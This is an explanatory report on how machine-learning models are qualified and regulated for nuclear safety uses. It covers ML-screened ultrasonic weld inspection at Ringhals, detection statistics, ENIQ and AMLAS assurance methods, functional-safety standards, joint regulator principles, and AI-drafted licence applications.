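Engineers have come closer to a fair test of a machine-learning model in weld inspection than in any other nuclear task. On 3 June 2025, inspectors at the Ringhals plant in Sweden used such a model for the first time in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, a report in the magazine of the American Society for Nondestructive Testing. Qualification means that a separate body has examined the equipment, the procedure and the people, and has concluded that together they can find the cracks that matter.

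The inspection covers the 60 to 80 metal tubes that pass through the steel lid of a pressurised-water reactor. EPRI Journal (2026) reports that inspections in the early 2000s found failures in one such tube and in a pipe weld at another plant, both linked to cracking in a nickel-based alloy. A crack that runs around a tube can eventually cause the tube to break off, leaving a hole in the reactor's cooling system.

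### What the model marks and what the inspector decides

The inspectors move a pair of probes along the tube. One sends a pulse of sound into the metal and the other listens. Some of the sound travels straight between the probes, just under the surface, and arrives first. If there is a crack, its tip scatters sound that arrives later. For a tip at depth d, midway between probes a distance 2s apart, the travel time is

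t = 2√(s² + d²) / c,

where c is the speed of sound in the metal. The path gets shorter as the probes approach the crack and longer as they leave it, so the tip draws an arc on the screen. A crack on the inner surface also interrupts the sound that travels straight across. A brief that EPRI published in October 2022 describes a model trained to recognise both patterns.

An analyst reads the equivalent of about four miles of data for each lid, and the suspicious part may be a quarter of an inch long, according to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025). The model flags about 3% of the data on average, and the inspector then decides whether each flagged region shows a crack or something harmless. In a 2022 field trial, about 56% of the flags came from the edge of the weld or from mechanical marks, and about 13% had no cause in the tube. *Applying AI in the Nuclear Industry* (Czeszumska,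 2025) compares 90 minutes of concentrated reading per tube without the model with two minutes when the model is used.

Inspectors can dismiss a false flag in seconds, so a missed crack is the more serious error.

### Probability of detection

Large cracks are usually easier to find than small ones, so engineers describe an inspection by its probability of detection, POD(a), the chance of finding a crack of size a. They run trials on cracks of known size, record each as a hit or a miss, and fit a curve to the results. A common choice is

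POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁ ln a)),

where the trial results determine β₀ and β₁. The usual criterion is a₉₀/₉₅, the crack size that the inspection finds at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. If the fitted curve reaches 90% at 3 mm, but the uncertainty in the fit means that the true figure could be as high as 4 mm, then a₉₀/₉₅ is 4 mm.

For a single crack size, engineers don't need the curve. An inspection that finds exactly 90% of such cracks would find 29 out of 29 with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. Because that is below 5%, 29 hits in 29 independent trials meet the criterion. The reasoning is the same as for failure-free tests of a protection system, but the target is much easier to meet. With one miss, engineers need 46 trials. Even an inspection that finds 95% of the cracks has only a 23% chance of finding all 29.

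With the curve, engineers need fewer cracks of each size because results at one size also help them estimate detection at others. But they have to assume that detection improves steadily with size.

### Making 20,000 images from three cracks

Test pieces with realistic cracks are expensive, and real cracked parts are scarce and may be radioactive. In *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019), Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues therefore used virtual flaws. They scanned a stainless-steel pipe weld containing three manufactured fatigue cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. Software compared each crack's signal, point by point, with the signal from an uncracked area to extract what the crack had added. It then inserted the extracted signal elsewhere in the scan, often at reduced strength to represent a smaller crack. This produced 20,000 images for training and validation.

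The team also copied patches of sound metal from one place to another so that the network could not learn to identify cracks just by spotting signs of editing.

The method assumes that signal strength matters most for detection, so a weakened echo from a deep crack can stand in for the echo from a shallow one. It also assumes that the echo would look much the same elsewhere in the weld, although the coarse grain of such welds scatters sound unevenly. The software can make many images, but they contain the shapes of only three cracks.

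### Models and inspectors compared

Virkkunen and colleagues tested their network on images that human inspectors had already judged, and reported that it outperformed them. The human results probably come from the trial in *Effect of feedback and variation in inspection reliability*, in which nine inspectors training for the highest certification level each judged 150 images. But the network's training and test images came from the same three cracks, so it had trained on thousands of variants of the cracks in its test, an advantage no inspector had. The result is good evidence that a network can detect a familiar crack in noise, but weak evidence that it would detect a new one.

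In *Virtual round robin*, Virkkunen, Koskinen and Jessen-Juhler (2021) showed more clearly how much inspectors differ. They sent the same data files to 12 inspectors, whose a₉₀/₉₅ ranged from 1.2 to 7.0 mm. Some missed large cracks for no clear reason, which contradicts the assumption behind the fitted curve. One file contained no flaws, but none of the 12 recognised this. A model that outperforms a human inspector may therefore outperform only the weaker ones.

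EPRI's 2022 trial covered 78 tubes during an outage at a US plant. EPRI's analysts read only the 2% of the data that the model flagged (463 feet instead of 4.4 miles) and reached the same results as the qualified inspectors who read everything. This comparison could not detect a crack that both groups missed. A test on old records from another US plant is more informative, because inspectors there had missed or misread cracks in several successive inspections. The model flagged 13% of the data in those records, including every cracked region and some sound metal.

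The most independent test comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which works for the NRC. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial model on dissimilar metal welds, which join pipes and nozzles made of different metals. The model came from Trueflaw, the Finnish company that developed the Ringhals system with EPRI. The model found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies that it found 37 out of 40. Its precision was 0.44, which implies about 47 false calls, more than half of all the calls it made. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from about 81% to 99%, so the test doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 90%.

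A later version found every flaw but made more false calls, as Elen also reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. Finding all 40 flaws would satisfy the 29-flaw rule if they were equally hard to find, but this set mixed fatigue cracks with machined notches, in pipes of different diameters. PNNL had also collected the test data by the same procedure as the training data, which favoured the model. It had yet to produce detection curves by flaw size.

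### What ENIQ asks for

European plants follow a framework from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), whose members include utilities, inspection companies and qualification bodies. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines practical trials with a technical justification, which is a written argument for why the inspection should work. According to *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007), the result is normally a statement of whether there is high confidence in the inspection for a particular system, component and range of defects.

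ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) adapts this framework to machine-learning models. It distinguishes four uses of these models and concludes that all of them need qualification.

| How inspectors use the model | Why or what to qualify |
|---|---|
| They analyse the data first, and the model checks it separately | The model's results may still influence them |
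| They read all the data and see the model's alerts | The alerts influence their judgement |
| They read only the areas that the model flags | Above all, finding and locating flaws |
| They leave the whole analysis to the model | Finding, locating, describing and measuring flaws |

In a conventional qualification, engineers can test a few of the cracks that are hardest to detect and argue from physics that the inspection will also find easier ones. That argument is weaker for a learned model, which may miss a crack with a strong echo because its training data contained few like it. ENIQ therefore expects more experimental evidence and suggests treating under-represented types of flaw as worst cases too. Without reasoning about worst cases, finding 10 cracks out of 10 shows only that the detection rate is above 74% at 95% confidence.

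The developers must freeze the model before qualification. The qualification body keeps its own data set, which nobody may use for training. ENIQ recommends a single blind trial instead of the usual open and blind trials. A trial may require the system to find every flaw at or above the target size. ENIQ's guidance doesn't cover models that keep learning in service, though it mentions that a second copy could learn in parallel and be qualified later.

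*Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* reports that the qualification bodies its researchers met considered the framework flexible enough for machine-learning systems. However, Trueflaw's chief executive, Iikka Virkkunen, helped draft the ENIQ guidance and led the 2019 comparison with inspectors.

### New shapes, metals and equipment

PNNL and Oak Ridge National Laboratory also tested networks on unfamiliar test pieces. Elen and colleagues give results for networks trained on a flat stainless-steel plate with four saw cuts and tested on two pipe sections, one with three fatigue cracks and the other with three fatigue cracks and four saw cuts.

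| Network and test piece | Flaw images missed | False calls on sound images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, first pipe | 128 of 128 | 0 of 352 |
| Classifier, second pipe | 8 of 270 | 0 of 327 |
| Anomaly detector, second pipe | 1 of 269 | 183 of 327 |

On the first pipe, the classifier labelled every image as sound, so it missed every flaw but was still 73% accurate. The two pipes seem to differ equally in shape from a flat plate, so an engineer could not have predicted from shape alone that the classifier would fail completely on one and do well on the other. Each set of images also came from only a few flaws, so the 128 misses were repeated images of just three cracks.

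ENIQ advises inspectors to watch the rate of false calls for early warning that a model is processing unfamiliar data. Because sound metal is far more common than cracks, ENIQ expects the model's errors on such data to appear first as more false calls. EPRI's experience fits this pattern. Where the equipment set-up was rare in the training data, the model flagged 13% of the data, including all the flaws, instead of the usual few per cent. But the classifier on the first pipe missed every crack without making a single false call, so watching that rate would not have alerted inspectors to the problem.

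More varied training data can help. In Elen and colleagues' tests, shifting the images, changing their brightness and adding noise raised the anomaly detectors' AUROC from between 0.6 and 0.98 to above 0.97. Retraining on data from the plant itself can also help. In the 2022 trial, EPRI's team retrained the model on site with three files from the previous outage, which reduced the flagged share from 5% to 2%, and checked it against benchmark data before using it. Under a qualified procedure, that retraining would have invalidated the qualification, so a plant has to choose between fitting the model better to its own equipment and keeping the qualification valid.

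EPRI's training data contained real cracks running along the tubes but none running around them, so the team added virtual flaws of the missing kind. In a mock qualification with more than five times the usual amount of data, the model flagged all the flawed regions, including cracks in both directions. But it flagged 13% to 59% of the data in these crowded test pieces.

### What inspectors may do now

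At Ringhals, the model screens all the data before the inspectors look at it. EPRI lent its American test pieces for the qualification, since the plant had none, and the Swedish Qualification Centre approved them. The model had to find every known flaw in the blind samples before any inspector could start. The inspectors then received the areas it had flagged, with access to the rest of the data, and every inspector passed. EPRI Journal doesn't report how many inspectors took the test or how they would have done without the model.

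During the first outage, the inspectors distrusted the model and reread everything. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and in the second outage they relied on it from the start. But rereading can reveal a miss only where there is a crack, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many cracks the lids contained, which EPRI Journal does not report. The blind samples are better evidence for trusting the model.

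American plants have less freedom to use machine learning. According to a guide that EPRI issued in February 2025, the model does not need qualification if trained staff use it as a backup to the normal inspection, and inspection companies can develop procedures to submit for qualification under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code. ENIQ's guidance would require qualification even for a backup check. The NRC's research does not itself authorise any use. PNNL's *The Nuclear Materials Check-Up* reported in June 2026 that the laboratory was still evaluating a screening tool.

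EPRI is extending its work to dissimilar metal welds and to the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel. It also planned to demonstrate prototypes for hand-held inspection in 2026. Analysis with no human review would need regulatory changes and much more evidence, according to EPRI Journal.

### Why accident diagnosis is harder to qualify

Weld inspectors follow a fixed procedure to look for a few kinds of crack in a known component. An advisory system that diagnoses accidents must handle combinations of faults that nobody has listed, and the readings it receives also change with what the crew does.

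Inspectors can also test a model on metal specimens. A workshop can make 29 cracks of the same size, and a qualification body can withhold them from the developers. Accidents are too rare to provide test cases for the adviser, so those have to come from a simulator.

Weld inspection also allows more time than accident diagnosis, where the crew may have to act on the first diagnosis within minutes. The reactor is shut down during the inspection, and a second inspector can read the recordings the next day. Cracks also tend to grow slowly, so the next outage may offer another chance to find one, although a frozen model will miss the same signal again until the crack has grown enough to change it.

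## What do standards and regulators accept?

The Ringhals inspectors could follow a qualification framework that specialists had already adapted to machine learning. Most other uses have no such framework, so an operator who wants to use a learned model has to persuade a regulator that it is safe enough. In the nuclear industry and several others, engineers often do this with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

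### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a monitor reads an emergency diesel generator's vibration during each monthly test run and reports worn bearings to a maintenance engineer. The station opens the engine every two years to inspect the bearings and wants to change this to every eight years. It claims that the generator will be no more likely to fail in an emergency. It argues that the monitor finds most worn bearings within weeks, which makes up for the longer gap between inspections. Its evidence includes maintenance records and the monitor's results on bearings known to be worn.

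Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. They split the main claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence supports each, and write the assumptions beside the claims that need them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the argument is valid only while those assumptions are true.

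A critic could defeat the station's case by finding a badly worn bearing that the monitor had repeatedly passed as sound, or by showing that a technician had mislabelled the test bearings. In the second case, the claim might still be true, but the station would have no evidence for it. A gap in the reasoning is the hardest flaw to spot. If all the tests used gentle runs, and some kinds of wear show only under heavy load, the conclusion wouldn't follow even if every document in the case were accurate.

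### Six stages for one monitor

AMLAS, from the University of York, is a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component while developers are building the component itself. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a car's pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 documents and other items of evidence. The generator figures below are invented.

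Engineers begin by working out what the plant needs, whatever technology supplies it. With inspections every two years, a new bearing defect stays hidden for one year on average. With inspections every eight years, a defect that the monitor misses would stay hidden for four. If the monitor misses a share m of defects and finds the rest at the next monthly run, about 0.04 years later on average, the average hidden time is

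4m + 0.04(1 − m) years.

This is no longer than the present one year if m is at most 24%. The monitor can miss more defects if a simple temperature alarm would catch some of those it misses. Hawkins and colleagues let engineers require less of a learned component when conventional equipment backs it up in this way.

In the second stage, engineers turn the plant's need into requirements they can test on the model. The monitor must find 80% of defects, a figure that includes some margin. It also needs a limit on false reports, because opening a healthy engine puts it out of service. If each inspection takes two days, moving from two-year to eight-year intervals saves 0.75 days a year. One false report every 32 monthly runs would use up that saving, so the monitor may flag no more than about 3% of healthy runs. Engineers must also require robustness, such as meeting both requirements in winter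 and after a technician refits the vibration sensor.

Hawkins and colleagues warn that machine-learning developers often leave requirements implicit in their data. This is a serious problem for rare events. From a data set of routine monthly tests, the developers would never learn that the generator also has to survive a fast start onto heavy load.

In the third stage, data management, the developers must show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Three kinds of run, four seasons and five degrees of wear make 60 combinations, and a station's own records would have no data for most of them. Hawkins and colleagues accept that full coverage is usually impossible, but require developers to identify and justify the gaps. They also require a separate set of verification data, chosen to make the model fail and hidden from its developers.

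In the fourth stage, the developers train candidate models and log their choices. If a model misjudges fast starts, they may have to go back and collect more data.

A separate team then verifies the chosen model on the hidden data. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor finds at least 80% of defects, the team needs to test it on 14 independent worn bearings with no misses. The team could also use a formal proof, but the proof has to concern something that matters in the plant. A proof that the monitor's answer stays the same when every reading changes by 1% is of little use for predicting what happens when a technician moves the sensor a few inches.

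The last stage is deployment. The station could run the monitor for some years while keeping its two-year inspections, which would test the whole system without relying on it. The trial would reveal false reports quickly but missed defects very slowly. If defects arise once in 100 generator-years, a station with four generators would wait 25 years on average for the first defect. The station must also keep checking its assumptions for as long as it uses the monitor. If the sensor moves, for example, the station could return to two-year inspections until engineers have tested the monitor again. Hawkins and colleagues require the same deployment checks for every later update.

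AMLAS makes gaps easier to find, but it doesn't define how much evidence is enough for a regulator. The acceptable level of risk is an input to the method, and a developer's justification for missing data may be little more than an opinion. The method also covers only one component at a time. If the station puts the same monitor on all four of its generators, one blind spot could cause it to miss worn bearings in several of them at once, and engineers would have to address that risk in the plant's safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety argument that covers the whole system.

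Paterson and colleagues developed the method mainly for models trained once on labelled examples, not for large language models. The method therefore fits the generator monitor much better than the document-search tools that American plants use most.

### Integrity levels and AI

Functional-safety standards cover equipment that must work correctly to protect people, such as an automatic trip. Under IEC 61508, engineers give each safety function an integrity level. The table shows the levels for functions that act no more than once a year. The last column gives the number of failure-free tests that would show, with 99% confidence, that a function meets the minimum requirement for that level.

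| Integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 |

The failure probability covers the sensor and the valve as well as the computer. Passing the tests would not be enough without the development work that the standard also requires. Britain's nuclear regulator does not accept claims of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for a single computer-based system, so no single computer can be credited with level 4 there.

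The edition in force dates from 2010. Its software part lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and marks that use as not recommended at levels 2 to 4. A third edition is nearly ready. Voting on its first part closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

BSI's draft of the new edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sorts AI software into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I software with existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for class III. Under the draft scope, the standard will apply to class I software by itself and to class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It will not apply to class III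 software, although engineers can still assign an integrity level to the hardware that runs it. A neural network that monitors a generator would probably belong to class II at best, since its developers cannot list the inputs on which it fails.

That second document is unfinished. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, contains examples of application and was still a draft when its voting and comment period closed on 10 April 2026. Until the series is complete, engineers have a published technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It describes risks and methods for three situations: AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Purdue's reactor is an example of the second. A technical report sets no requirements,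 so a supplier cannot claim to comply with it as it could with a standard.

The draft of IEC 61508 also leaves out detailed requirements for human factors. This matters little for an automatic trip, but the safety of a diagnostic adviser depends on how the crew responds to it.

Nuclear plants have their own versions of these standards. IEC 61513 adapts IEC 61508 to nuclear instrumentation, and IEC 60880 covers software for the most important safety functions. Neither was written with AI in mind. The Canadian, British and American regulators think AI-specific nuclear standards are unlikely in the near future, and they recommend starting from the existing ones in the meantime.

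Paterson and colleagues are less hopeful, and say established methods for assuring conventional software do not apply to learned components. Both positions have some merit. A station can use existing standards to control versions of the generator monitor, protect its data links and test its computer. But those standards also call for tracing each requirement to the part of the software that meets it, and a trained network has no such part.

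### The three regulators' paper

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) set out shared principles for AI and divided its uses into four regions. The regulators supplied the table's examples for regions three and four, but not the illustrative ones for regions one and two.

| Region | If the AI fails | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
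| One | Little or no effect on safety | A person, with help from the AI | Searching old event reports |
| Two | Little or no effect on safety | The AI, with little or no supervision | Reordering office supplies |
| Three | Possibly a serious effect | A person, who has time to check the output | Helping to design or maintain safety systems |
| Four | Possibly a serious effect | The AI, with too little time for a check | Optimising control and protection |

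Operators have the most freedom in region one. In region three they need a robust way to check every output, because an unnoticed error could have serious consequences, and one AI system used at several reactors could cause the same failure at all of them. In region four, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the harm.

A use of AI can matter more to safety than it first appears. The regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbine and identifies work that the plant could drop. The turbine is not a safety system, but less maintenance could lead to more unnecessary turbine trips, each of which could trip the reactor and place a demand on its protection system. An operator who considered only the AI's immediate output, a list of maintenance jobs, would put this use in the wrong region.

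The generator monitor seems to belong in region three, because it helps to maintain a safety system and an engineer sees its reports. If it reports a worn bearing, the engineer can open the engine to check. But opening the engine is also the only sure way to check a report that the bearings are sound, and the station wants to skip that inspection. For missed defects, the monitor is therefore closer to region four than its slow pace suggests.

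The regulators prefer the simplest technology that works, since engineers can analyse its failures more completely. They say AI may complicate a system unnecessarily, and if an operator uses it, a simple conventional device alongside it may be the best protection against unknown failures. For an AI aid in a control room, they would expect the operator to find the closest existing standards, identify the gaps, and address the remaining risk. They are less concerned where failure does little harm and the benefit is clear, as when AI lets workers stay away from a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material.

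Their most important technical statement is that no current method can quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They conclude that the component's integrity may have to come from the architecture, meaning the conventional equipment around it, such as a hard limit on its commands.

Failure-free tests can bound a frozen model's failure probability, but the bound holds only for an assumed operating profile, which a regulator may doubt. A system can also be designed so that conventional technology steps in to prevent the consequences of a model's failure, but regulators acknowledge that this is not possible in some uses. For example, a fixed limit cannot be used to check whether a diagnosis of a steam leak is correct.

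The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and a use that one of the three regulators accepts may not satisfy the others. Operators can use it to anticipate regulators' questions, but it doesn't specify what answers would be sufficient.

### Positions in the United States and elsewhere

A month after that paper appeared, the US regulator, the NRC, published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The review found the framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification or more guidance. This finding can be consistent with the three regulators' view that existing standards do not give enough assurance for high-consequence uses. A rule requiring a protection system to be reliable applies to any technology, but it doesn't specify what evidence would show that a neural network is reliable.

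NRC officials said at a workshop in September 2026 that the agency would publish a refreshed AI strategy within months, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Most of what they described is meant to help the agency's own staff spend less time on administration and find information faster. On AI at nuclear plants, chief AI officer Caroline Carusone said the agency needs to understand what the technology does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail, but she did not announce criteria for accepting it.

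The regulators' newest joint work is also mostly about their own use of AI. The US NRC, France's nuclear safety authority ASNR and the German research organisation GRS are working on a framework for using language software in oversight. The NRC's part covers sorting reports of events at plants. Adelard's 2026 report for Britain's nuclear regulator deals more directly with AI inside plants.

Britain's regulator and the Environment Agency have also tried out AI safety cases before any plant depended on them, holding workshops on mock cases for two AI applications. IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) reports that they recommended introducing AI in phases and comparing its benefits with those of existing technology.

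The IAEA report calls regulatory requirements for AI in nuclear work "nascent". Its contributors recommend isolating AI from safety-critical systems such as reactor control, and matching scrutiny to risk. They also recommend talking to the regulator even when a use does not affect a plant's licence. Under their advice, the station in the generator example may have to give the vibration sensor a higher safety classification if it relies on the monitor to justify fewer inspections.

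The IAEA report's advice on retraining is weaker. It says retraining should not affect the licensing basis unless it significantly changes a tool's function or effect on safety. But an operator can't know whether safety has changed without testing the new version. A retrained version can meet its target more often and still have worse failures, as the reactor controller did. York's requirement to repeat the deployment checks after every update is safer. The IAEA report does not represent a consensus of the agency's member states.

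The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if the supplier intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The law requires suppliers of such systems to manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation and build in event logs. They must also design the system for human oversight and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Operators must assign competent people to oversee it.

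An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review). The generator monitor would probably count as a safety component, but a document search tool probably would not. The Act sets no maximum failure probability, so a European operator would still have to agree on one with its nuclear regulator.

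### Can AI write the safety documents?

AI can also help write the documents that regulators use to judge safety. In the US Energy Department's experiment, AI took one day to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application. A team normally needs four to six weeks, according to FedScoop. Two national laboratories, Microsoft, the start-up Everstar and the NRC took part.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, who both specialise in software safety, object that writing a safety analysis is part of understanding the risk. The generator example supports their objection. The 3% limit on false reports came from comparing the time those reports would take up with the time saved by inspecting every eight years instead of every two. An engineer who received a finished document containing that figure might approve it without noticing that it depends on those intervals. If the station later chose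 to inspect every four years, the limit would have to fall to about 2%, but it might not occur to anyone to change it.

The objection has less force against this experiment because the AI converted an existing safety analysis into another form, and someone had presumably already done much of the thinking. The objection would apply fully to an AI system that wrote the analysis itself. But even a conversion involves choices, such as which assumptions to carry over and how prominently to state them.

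Supporters reply that experts review every draft. Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, also said of the agency's own use of AI that its staff are "always validating". Whether review is enough depends partly on how much time the experts spend on it. At half an hour per page, one expert would need 104 hours, or 13 working days, to review 208 pages. That would still save a good deal of work. But an expert who reviewed the whole draft in an afternoon would have just over a minute per page, and could do little except check that it read well.

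Giving reviewers more time would not solve the whole problem, because checking a statement against its source is easier than noticing a hazard that the draft leaves out. People who write an analysis from scratch have to ask what could go wrong, while reviewers tend to start from the hazards already listed.

Safety cases written by people can also be paper exercises. In 2006, a fire on a British Nimrod military aircraft killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A fair test therefore has to compare AI drafts with human ones.

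Researchers could run such a test by removing some known hazards from safety analyses and adding some errors. One group of experts would review AI-written applications based on these analyses, and another would write the applications themselves. The researchers would then count how many of the removed hazards and added errors each group found. They would need to plant many of these flaws, because if reviewers found 27 of 30, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would still run from about 73% to 98%. The researchers could also question both groups about the plant without the document in front of them, which would test Khlaaf and Guerra's point directly.

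The regulator's review is a further check, but it has to be independent of the applicant's. NRC staff already use Microsoft's Copilot, and the agency is exploring AI for licensing work. If an applicant and a regulator used similar models, both could miss the same hazard. The regulator's experts could keep their review independent by listing the hazards they expect before they open the application.
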